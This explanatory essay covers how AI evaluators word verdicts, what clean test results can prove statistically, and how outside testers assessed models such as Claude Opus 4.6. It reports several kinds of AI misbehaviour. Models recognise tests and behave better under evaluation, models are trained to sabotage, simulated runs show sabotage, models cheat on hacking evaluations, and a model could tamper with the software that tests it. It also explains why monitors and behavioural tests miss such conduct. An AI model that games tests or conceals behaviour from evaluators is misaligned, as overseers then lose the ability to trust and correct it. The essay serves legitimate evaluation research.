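# AI evaluation verdicts that report mismatch or insufficient evidence instead of certifying safety

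## What do match, drift and unverifiable mean, and how do they differ from safe?

AI evaluation means testing an AI system to learn what it can do, how it behaves and what harm it might cause. Evaluators include the system's developers, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, independent research groups and auditors. Some tests happen before release and others while people are already using the system. The evaluator then reports a verdict, which is a category such as pass, fail, safe or unsafe.

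People who never see the tests act on the verdict, so evaluators have reason to argue about its wording. An oversight tool can report that a system passed or is safe. It can also make a narrower claim by comparing the system with a stated reference (a written policy, an approved earlier version, or a numerical threshold). It then reports "match" if the system matches the reference, "drift" if the system has drifted from it, or "unverifiable" if the evidence does not allow the comparison.

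### From observation to decision

Suppose a company uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision. Deleting files is one of the riskier things it does, so the company wants it to ask first. In testing, version A asked for confirmation in 90% of the tests that involved deleting files, and the company approved it. Now version B has arrived, and an evaluator has to compare it with A. Four things come out of that work, and people often run them together:

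- The observation: B asked for confirmation in 890 of 1,000 deletion tests.
- The claim under test: on tasks like these, B asks about as often as A did, give or take five percentage points. The evaluator fixed that margin before running anything.
- The verdict: match.
- The decision: the company gives B to all its programmers, or to ten of them for a month, or to nobody.

It is easy to miss when a claim goes beyond what was measured. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a measured score of 75%. Calling the system proficient in competition-level algebra interprets that score, and calling it a human-level mathematical reasoner goes much further, since reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability. The paper's rule is that a claim needs more evidence the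 further it goes beyond the measurement. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers based on the same work, recommends checking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

There is good reason to separate decisions from claims, although Salaudeen and colleagues classify decisions as a kind of claim. Srivastava's (2026) *R-BED*, a proposed and so far untried method for linking tests to deployment, records the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the deployment decision separately. A passing test does not by itself settle a claim, and once a claim is settled, someone must still decide what to do. For example, a company with hourly backups and a company with none could reasonably make opposite decisions about the coding agent from the same verdict on B.

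### What "safe" adds

A report that B matches A describes one comparison of one behaviour with one reference. Calling B safe is a much broader claim, because it covers all future use, including every task, user, and setting of B's tools and permissions.

A match does not establish safety, because the model may stay the same while the system around it changes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that enabling a new tool, relaxing a filter or rerouting some users to another model can materially change the risk. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) likewise states that a successful verification confirms only the conditions that the verifier checked. Real use also differs from testing. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, note that evaluators do most pre-release work in controlled environments. An AI system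 may also respond differently to the same input on two occasions. Some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

More and better tests would narrow those gaps, but they wouldn't address another that Srivastava raises, which is that a system can cause harm without malfunctioning. B does exactly what the test rewards when it asks a programmer whether to delete 400 files, but if the programmer is tired and clicks yes, the files are gone.

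The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot. The institute thought the science was "too nascent" for certification, which is a statement, meant for others to rely on, that a system meets a standard.

A match with A also doesn't show that A was safe. Version A deleted files without asking in one test out of ten, and a version B that matches it will do much the same. If the company was wrong to approve A, approving B because it matches would repeat the mistake. The test also didn't check whether A deleted the right files once it had permission. A version B that asked in 99% of tests would be a mismatch, but the company would probably prefer it to A. A mismatch therefore doesn't show that B is unsafe.

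An evaluator who compares each version only with the previous one can miss small changes that add up. Suppose B asks in 86% of tests, version C in 82% and version D in 78%. Each is within five points of its predecessor, so the evaluator reports three matches in a row, even though D is twelve points below A. Srivastava leaves this build-up out of the method and advises organisations to set a limit on cumulative change. Comparing each new version with A as well would reveal the build-up.

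### The vocabulary

With the example in hand, the verdicts are as follows.

- *Match*: the evidence shows that the system agrees with the reference within a margin fixed beforehand. B asks in 89% of 1,000 tests.
- *Mismatch*: the evidence shows that the system departs from the reference by more than the margin. B asks in 70%.
- *Drift*: a mismatch that has arisen over time or between versions. An agent that has never followed the company's written policy is in mismatch with the policy, but it has not drifted from it.
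- *Inconclusive*: the comparison was valid, but the data are too few or too close to the line to decide it. B asks in 17 of 20 tests.
- *Unverifiable*: the evidence needed for the comparison is missing, invalid or out of reach. The logs show which files disappeared but not whether B asked.

"Insufficient evidence" covers both inconclusive and unverifiable verdicts, which should be kept separate because their remedies differ. Another thousand tests will usually resolve an inconclusive comparison. But if a verdict is unverifiable because the logs omit the agent's questions, more tests won't help, since the new logs will omit them too.

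Engineers also use the word "drift" for a change in the inputs. If programmers start giving B messier clean-up jobs, its rate of asking may fall although nothing about B has changed. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) warns that operators may mistake such a shift for a fault. Any kind of drift also has to be measured from a starting point. Rao and colleagues report that participants at workshops held by the US standards agency NIST in 2025 were still asking whether anyone had established performance baselines, and how large a deviation should trigger a review.

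*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. Even if A and B take identical tests, B may word its question in a way that the scoring script fails to recognise, which makes B look worse than it is. Or B may be able to tell that it is in a test (evaluation awareness) and behave better there. In either case the two percentages no longer measure the same thing, and if nobody can repair the measurement, the right verdict is "unverifiable", however close the numbers are.

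Missing records are a more mundane cause, easy to overlook because the headline result looks normal. One evaluation may keep the agent's tool calls and permission decisions while another keeps little more than a success flag, yet both can report the same outcome. In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) scored existing records of agent runs on twelve fields that an auditor would need to reconstruct a decision. Four inputs that looked alike on the surface scored between 0.458 and 0.833 on a scale from 0 to 1. This small exploratory demonstration shows that evaluations with the same result can differ in how much evidence supports them, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

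### How likely, and how well tested

A graded output is a tool output with three or more ordered levels, such as low, medium and high risk. "Insufficient evidence" does not belong in the middle of such a scale, because the levels describe how likely or how severe a problem is, while "insufficient evidence" describes how well anyone has tested for it. Two cases show that these can vary independently.

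Two agents could each have 1,000 fully logged deletion tests, with one deleting without asking in 10 tests and the other in 500. The evidence is equally good for both, but the second agent is fifty times as likely to delete without asking.

The agent that failed to ask in 500 of 1,000 tests has about a 50% chance of making its next deletion without confirmation. An evaluator who knows nothing about a new, untested agent might also estimate 50%, for lack of anything better. The two estimates are the same, but only the first is based on test results.

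Climate scientists and US intelligence analysts also have to separate how likely something is from how good the evidence is. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, told the scientists of the UN's climate panel to keep likelihood apart from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts. The scientists may use "about as likely as not" only for a probability of 33 to 66%, not to express a lack of knowledge. *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University found that sentences mixing the two had confused senior readers.

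In AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a study of AI in safety-critical engineering work, describes the opposite case, a favourable result with too little evidence behind it. The stress ratios were favourable, at 0.526 or less, but the researchers withheld a pass because they lacked the required evidence that the analysis had converged, roughly that it had settled on a stable answer. They marked the affected clauses for adjudication and did not change the thresholds.

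An evaluator can usually choose to test more, and that choice depends on how much evidence is behind a probability. A 50% estimate after 1,000 tests and a 50% estimate after none call for different decisions about further testing. For a single bet, the probability is enough, since, as a Bayesian might point out, it already takes thin evidence into account. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, recommend reporting the probability with a judgement of how strong the knowledge behind it is. They add that weak knowledge does not imply a bad assessment, because a careful evaluator with little data may have done better work than a careless one with plenty.

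Likelihood and sufficiency do interact, though, because a finding of safe depends more on complete records than a finding of unsafe does. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks in AI agents that work in a user's workspace, classes a run as unsafe if it shows even one unsafe signal from a predefined list. If there is no such signal, the researchers then check whether the records are good enough to support a finding of safe. In the same way, one logged deletion without a question proves that B sometimes fails to ask, but a log with no such deletions is good evidence that B always asks only if the logging would have recorded them.

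### Reading an alarm

Four quantities describe how far to trust a tool that raises alarms. Suppose a company runs an automated drift checker on 1,000 updates to its agent, and a thorough manual review later determines which updates had drifted.

| | Had drifted | Had not drifted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alarm | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of drifted updates that set off the alarm, here 80 of 100, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of unchanged updates that did not set it off, here 810 of 900, or 90%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that were correct, here 80 of 170, or 47%. More than half the alarms were false, although the checker was right about most updates.

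The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a result is if the condition is present than if it is absent. For an alarm, the ratio is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. Multiplying the odds before the check by this ratio gives the odds after it. The odds that an update had drifted were 100 to 900, or 1 to 9, so after an alarm they are 8 to 9, which is the same 47% probability.

Predictive value depends on how common drift is. If only 10 of the 1,000 updates had drifted, the same checker would raise about 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and its positive predictive value would fall to about 7%. In the table, 98% of the updates without an alarm had not drifted, but that figure is high partly because 90% of all updates had not drifted. The likelihood ratio of "no alarm" is 20% divided by 90%, about 0.22. The table also has no row for updates that the checker could not assess.

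### Who faces the choice

Evaluators often have to choose the wording of a verdict under pressure. Brundage and colleagues describe companies pushing their safety teams to sign off early to meet a release date. Developers benefit from a word that customers recognise, since an audit credential can help to win contracts. Regulators need thresholds, and Salaudeen and colleagues observe that the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classing a model as a systemic risk. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which grew out of workshops at the European Commission's AI Office, stresses that risk usually depends on how people can access a model and what they build it into, so an evaluation has to consider both.

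Users are in the weakest position. Few of them can repeat the tests, and *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that a supplier's evidence about general capability does not show whether a customer's own workflow preserves the conditions of testing. Users also have to act even if the verdict is "insufficient evidence". The same work sensibly proposes asking whether one course of action is justified under every possibility that the evidence leaves open. If the company blocks all deletions in the operating system until a person approves them, it may not need to know whether B requests approval as often as A. If no such action exists, users need the missing evidence to justify a decision.

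*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* describes a risk in each policy. A passed safety gate may create false assurance. A tool that declines to judge may decline mostly on rare, little-used components, which would leave failures that affect only a few people unevaluated.

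## What can a clean test result prove?

How much assurance a passed test deserves can be partly calculated. Suppose the company's evaluator gives version B of the coding agent 520 clean-up tasks, and the agent never deletes a file outside its assigned folder. An agent that occasionally makes this mistake would sometimes complete all 520 tasks without making it, so the evaluator needs to know which failure rates the clean result rules out.

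### Zero failures in 520 tests

If B fails on a share p of such tasks, it passes one task with probability 1 − p and n independent tasks in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 tasks would happen about 0.5% of the time, so a rate that high is hard to believe. At 0.1%, it would happen 59% of the time.

Statisticians usually use a 5% threshold. The highest failure rate p that would still produce no failures in n tests 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n. For 520 tests, the exact bound is 0.57%, or one failure in 174 tasks.

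B could therefore pass all 520 tests and still delete the wrong files in 57 of every 10,000 tasks. The probability that B's true rate is below 0.57% also depends on how plausible the different rates were before the test. The calculation leaves this out, so the bound does not mean that the probability is 95%.

### How far a clean result should move belief

The bound goes back to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. Kaur thinks critics who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless go too far, because anyone can calculate which claims a given benchmark supports. The central quantity is the *evidential ceiling*, the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget.

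The calculation compares two possible harm rates, a worrying one and an acceptable one. Kaur usually makes the acceptable rate half the worrying one, since a 50% reduction is what safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then

[(1 − worrying rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]ⁿ.

A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, is about 14 times as probable with a failure rate of 0.5% as with a rate of 1%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the higher one a probability of about 7%. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds, and this result carries 3.8 bits.

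With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same 520 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.77, or 0.4 bits. The probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%, which barely justifies running the test. Even at the higher rate, 520 prompts would produce only about 0.5 failures on average, so seeing none is unsurprising.

Solving the formula for n gives the number of tests needed. If the evaluator wants a likelihood ratio of τ or lower, and the acceptable rate is a fraction r of the worrying rate p, n must be at least about −ln τ / (p(1 − r)). A harm that is ten times as rare needs ten times as many tests, as Kaur's figures for r = 0.5 show.

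| What a clean result would establish | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the worrying rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system at the worrying rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur multiplies the prior odds of the worrying rate by how many times worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one, then sets τ at 1 divided by the result. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse needs those odds to fall a hundredfold.

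Kaur's two theorems use this formula and assume a maximum feasible number of tests, which Kaur sets at 100,000. Under the first theorem, if a harm occurs above a certain rate, some feasible number of clean tests will shift the odds as far as required. Under the second, no feasible number will do so below that rate, however varied the prompts. If the requirement is only to halve the odds, that rate is about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000.

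A clean test result can justify a pass verdict for common harms, provided that the verdict states its bound and the tests are independent and suit the claim. With at least 299 prompts, a system with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of wrongly passing, and seven of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed are that large. Even the largest suite, with 2,100 prompts, is too small for much rarer harms, because a system with a harm rate of 0.01% would still pass it 81% of the time.

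Kaur does not claim that help with biological or chemical weapons falls below the boundary, because nobody has good measurements of those rates. For harms that do fall below it, Kaur recommends relying on evidence other than benchmarks. The limit of 100,000 is an assumption about cost, and cheaper automated testing could raise it, but a tenfold increase would only extend testing to harms ten times as rare.

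A stricter scoring rule might help more. If the evaluator also counts B's attempts to open folders it has no reason to open, the measured rate goes up and fewer tests are needed. But the clean result is then about attempts as well as deletions, and someone has to show that attempts predict deletions.

### One failure against a clean sheet

Whether one observed failure should count for more than many clean tests depends on the harm rates being compared, although most people would probably take the failure more seriously than any number of clean tests. For 520 tests and rates that differ by a factor of two, Kaur calculates that zero failures and one failure are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13%. In general, this rate is ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)), where n is the number of tests and r is the lower harm rate divided by the higher one, so it falls as the number of tests grows.

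A single failure provides more evidence than a clean result below the crossing rate, and less above it. At a rate of 0.1%, the failure provides 0.6 bits and the clean result 0.4. At 0.01%, the failure provides about 26 times as much evidence as the clean result. At 1%, the clean result provides 3.8 bits and the failure 2.8.

Both results in that last comparison are evidence for the lower failure rate, which makes the comparison less surprising. A system that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 tests, so even a single failure favors the lower rate. One failure counts against the system only if the higher rate is below about 0.27%. A clean result is therefore stronger evidence for safety than one failure is against it only when the higher rate falls in a narrow range, from about 0.13% to 0.27%.

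One reproduced failure also proves that B can delete files outside its folder. No number of clean tests would be strong evidence that it can't, because an agent that could do it but rarely did would produce nearly the same results.

### What counts as one test

All these figures assume that the tests are independent, but benchmark prompts often aren't. Many may share a template, and a model that refuses one prompt from a template will tend to refuse the rest. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between responses to them. Kaur's example has 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, which gives a divisor of 3.4. The 520 prompts then provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

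A test result also depends on whether evaluators count prompts or responses. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported responses more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and it did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. As Kaur points out, nobody can therefore calculate the rate of harmful responses, which is the rate that matters to users because they receive individual responses.

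Skilled red teamers can get a lot of evidence from few trials. Suppose a red-teaming campaign draws out the harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the likelihood ratio is 10% divided by 90%, or one ninth. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would give a ratio of only 10% divided by 15%, or two thirds. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to make a clean result informative. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert tried a hundred prompts, because each attempt built on the last.

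Evaluators can learn how often a method catches unsafe models only by trying it on models known to be unsafe, and Kaur notes that laboratories almost never report the results of such tests. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit this way, using models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three sabotage-trained models and flagged neither of two benign models.

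That result is encouraging, but it comes from only five models. At 95% confidence, catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and raising no false alarms on the other two models is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 78%. The researchers also had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result covers only overt sabotage.

### Tests that resemble real use

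A clean result puts an upper limit on the harm rate for the kind of inputs the evaluator used. Evaluators can apply that limit to deployment only if they have some reason to think that real inputs are similar. A large sample doesn't help if the tests differ from deployment in a way that matters.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives where it snows all the time. If snow appears in one test drive in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 drives for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. Suppose they have made 520 drives, and the car is either safe everywhere or unsafe whenever it snows. Srivastava's bound implies that any method of estimating the owner's risk from those drives will be off by at least 24 percentage points on average in the worst case.

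Evaluators can deliberately try conditions that their usual tests leave out, such as driving a car in snow. When they choose their own tests, the minimum error that Srivastava's proofs guarantee is far smaller. Srivastava shows a large gap between testing and deployment in that case only by assuming a trigger hidden by cryptography, which evaluators could not feasibly find without the secret key. So the proofs are mainly a warning about triggers that nobody has thought of or that someone has deliberately concealed.

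The test itself may be such a trigger. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, write that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, shows that a model that always follows the rules and a model that follows them only when it detects a test can produce identical test results. Observed compliance therefore shows only that the model belongs to a class that includes both, and more of the same testing won't separate them. This holds only if the model can recognise the test and change its behaviour accordingly.

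Artificial tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) found that Google's Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs, often out of what the researchers call overeagerness. Making the simulations more realistic and removing nudges towards misbehaviour tended to bring sabotage close to zero. Both rates can be correct measurements of the same models, so either would be hard to interpret without a description of the test.

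Kaur tried to measure how far benchmarks are from real use by comparing the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with 9,089 ordinary user queries. The benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The benchmarks' designers were trying to imitate attackers, not ordinary users, so this result is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it may seem. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmark prompts with.

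Even on the right kind of input, a model may have learned to refuse particular wordings without becoming safer. Attackers have bypassed refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role-play. Kaur therefore recommends reporting how consistent the results are across rewordings, and how much better attacks work when they come from families the evaluator held back.

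### When two runs leave the same record

Monitoring a system in use avoids some of these problems because the inputs are real, but a monitor depends on its records. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that in some cases no monitor can certify that a system has not drifted. They use "drift" for any departure from the authorised goal, including one present from the start.

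Their example is a coding agent that has to update a company's billing service and addresses it through an alias, a name that the company's infrastructure translates into a destination. The alias leads to billing in one run and to payroll in another, but the agent receives the same responses in both. The two logs are identical, so a monitor that reads only the log must give the same verdict on both runs, and one of those verdicts will be wrong. Adding more monitors doesn't help if they all read the same log.

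The logic is hard to fault, so the argument depends on whether two such runs can occur. Li and colleagues say that this has to be shown for each deployment, and that having a goal set from outside isn't enough to establish it. If each service proves its identity in a way that the agent can't mistake, the logs will differ and the problem disappears. For a question such as whether the code compiles, the record may contain everything needed for a verdict. One could also object that the agent in the example hasn't changed its goal and that somebody has merely redirected an alias, though payroll gets the update either way.

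The standard of proof is also very strict. Certification here means a correct yes or no on every run that the deployment allows. If the alias drifted once in 10,000 runs, a monitor that always reported "no drift" would be right 99.99% of the time but would miss every case of drift. Li and colleagues accept that sampling and reliable outside labels can support useful statistical guarantees. A monitor that may also answer "unverifiable" can avoid the error altogether by giving that answer when the record fits both drift and no drift.

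Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it will keep its goal forever. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do. The result matters less in practice than it sounds because it concerns arbitrary programs and an unlimited future. For the simple systems in the proof, an evaluator could check any fixed number of steps by simulating them.

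### The AI Security Institute on certification

The AI Security Institute (AISI) was cautious about certification early on. In 2024, Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the institute's results did not formally designate systems as safe or unsafe. AISI later said the science was too new for certification, in a post it dates to 24 October 2024.

In the same post, the institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out nearly everything a motivated attacker could get from a system. It also warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. It still thought independent testing was valuable for checking what companies say about their own systems and for improving their safeguards.

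Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, quoted the statement to support their view that evaluations cannot give total confidence in a model's safety. They nevertheless proposed a treaty under which an international network of institutes would audit models and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Regulators can act on bad test results even if they cannot certify that a model is safe.

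The institute has done a great deal of testing in the two years since that statement. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says this work aims to find vulnerabilities in safeguards and show where models may create security risks. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first guidance for outside evaluators from a network of public institutes, on topics such as choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and keeping logs.

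Some of the difficulties have persisted. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking ability. It also found that agents' measured capability changed when it let them use more computing power, so a clean result under one limit may not hold under a higher one. Neither the factsheet nor the announcement of the guidance mentions certification, so it is unclear whether AISI would still call the science too young for it.

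## How do AI evaluators word their findings now?

When a company releases a major AI model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a document that describes the tests and explains the decision to release. Many cards include findings from outside testers such as METR and Apollo Research. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Apollo Research looks mainly for *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

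An absolute verdict describes one model by itself. A relative verdict compares it with a baseline, usually an earlier model. Sometimes an evaluator declines to conclude anything. All three appear in Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, a web page with one-line findings from its tests, in METR's reports on OpenAI's models, and in developers' own system cards, such as Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 (both 2026).

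| Evaluator | Model | Wording | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | "low-risk incremental improvement" | Relative |
| Apollo Research | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | "unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm via scheming" | Absolute |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | "the model's overall safety profile is very good" | Absolute |
| Apollo Research | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | "We declined to provide any formal assessment" | Refusal |
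| Apollo Research | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | no evidence of "substantially elevated risk" against "tested baseline models" | Relative |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | "we do not consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement" | Refusal, for one measurement |
| Apollo Research | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | no evidence of "substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the tested baselines" | Relative |
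| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 (2026) | "does not exceed Mythos 5's CB-relevant risk" (chemical and biological) | Relative |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low" | Absolute |

Apollo's wording seems to have shifted around the end of 2025. In November and December, it judged that two successive OpenAI models were probably incapable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. It didn't make that claim in any of its six summaries from 2026. A likely reason is that models became more capable. In February 2026, Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex had near-perfect scores on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research and beat the human baselines. These are one-line summaries, so the full reports may well show a less clear change.

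Some absolute verdicts are stated as levels. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI still released both models. The levels describe what a model can do, and the company decides separately whether its safeguards are good enough.

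The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's risk report of July 2025 used coloured zones, where green meant routine deployment, yellow meant stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red meant suspension. The laboratory placed no model in the red zone, but for biological and chemical risks it could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. The scheme had no colour for that finding, so the laboratory had to explain it in words.

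### Apollo declines to assess Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 (a version saved during training) on 24 January 2026, and another on 26 January. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, because of this evaluation awareness, it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment. The statement it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card says the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

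In the vocabulary of match and mismatch, Apollo's verdict was "unverifiable", since more of the same tests would not have helped.

The AI Security Institute faced a similar problem with the same model but worded its result differently. It spent three working days testing whether an early snapshot would sabotage AI safety research and reported that it found no instances. It then listed reasons for caution. The model might sabotage research very rarely, wait until it was confident of escaping detection, or respond to some other trigger. It might also have recognised the tests. The institute had tried only a limited number of scenarios, all about one kind of sabotage.

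The institute's figures also show why a model's remarks are a poor measure of evaluation awareness. Opus 4.6 mentioned being in an evaluation in only 2.3% of interactions, against about 11% for the two older Claude models in the comparison, but it was better at recognising evaluations. When the institute asked it which of two conversations was an evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, while the older models managed 62% and 72%. Given a single conversation, it recognised an evaluation 45.5% of the time, against 15% or less for the older models. In its own tests, Apollo saw many remarks about being evaluated, which suggests that their frequency depends heavily on the test.

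Both testers had found nothing alarming, and both doubted what that meant. Anthropic wrote that the institute's findings largely corroborated its own analysis, but it couldn't use Apollo's result in the same way. This is an advantage of refusing, since a developer can quote "no instances" from a reported result and leave the limits to a later paragraph (Anthropic, to its credit, printed them in full). The drawback is that a refusal leaves out some information. Three days without sabotage is weak evidence, but readers can judge its strength for themselves if an institute reports it with its limits.

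Anthropic released the model on 5 February, twelve days after Apollo first had access, with the security and misuse safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3. The company had plenty of other evidence about the model's alignment. An automated auditor had conducted about 2,400 simulated investigations of the model, and another AI model had scored the transcripts. Anthropic's staff had also reviewed training data and reports from people who used the model before release.

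Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representations associated with being in a test and repeated some of the audits. They concluded that evaluation awareness might modestly reduce bad behaviour in tests, but that a much less aware Opus 4.6 would still behave substantially better than the older Opus 4.1 and only slightly worse than the audits had shown. This addresses Apollo's worry more directly than further ordinary tests would, because it estimates how much the awareness affects behaviour. However, the estimate is the developer's own, and it depends on the researchers having suppressed the right representations.

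Anthropic also disclosed that its engineers had used Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to debug the software that evaluated it. A misaligned model could in principle have tampered with its own tests. The company considered this risk small, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model, but that finding presumably relied in part on the same software. Its other reason, that models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have such goals, avoids this circularity.

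One criticism is that Anthropic treated Apollo's refusal as unimportant. The card's explanation of the release decision doesn't mention the refusal, or any delay or extra safeguard that resulted from it. I think the criticism is partly right. If Apollo's tests provide no evidence either way, they shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the risk. But the lack of a planned outside assessment is relevant to whether Anthropic should have gathered more evidence before release, and on that question Anthropic says in the card only that it remains interested in working with Apollo.

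### When a capability test stops ruling anything out

The same card contains another kind of non-verdict, which did have a consequence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to add safeguards once a model crosses certain capability thresholds. One threshold, AI R&D-4, is reached when a model could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works entirely remotely.

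Nobody can test that directly in a few days, so Anthropic used easier tasks as "rule-out" tests. A model that fails them presumably can't do the whole job, but passing them doesn't show that it can. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores beyond which the tests could no longer straightforwardly rule the ability out. Anthropic repeated a warning from its previous card that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult".

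Anthropic ruled the threshold out anyway, relying mainly on staff impressions and a survey. None of the 16 employees surveyed believed Opus 4.6 could fully automate such a role with current or near-future scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work). Some thought it already could with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. That matters because an experimental scaffold more than doubled the performance of Anthropic's standard one on one automated test. The survey is useful evidence because these employees knew the job and had used the model, but they also worked for the company that wanted to release it.

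When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable frontier model, to the standard required above the AI R&D-4 threshold, so that its compliance would not depend on a difficult and subjective judgement. It published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February, five days after releasing the model. Doubt about the threshold therefore led to a report that a confident "below the threshold" finding would not have required, while Apollo's refusal led to nothing comparable. This seems to be because Anthropic had decided in advance what to do about doubt over the threshold.

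For biological and other weapons of mass destruction, the company again judged the model to be below the next threshold but reported substantial uncertainty. One reason was its limited knowledge of who might misuse a model and what help they would need. Further tests of the model would not provide this knowledge, which was limited partly because the company lacked access to restricted information.

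Disagreement over such thresholds has since become public. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Separating these two questions is sensible because a model can set off an early warning while the risk is still low.

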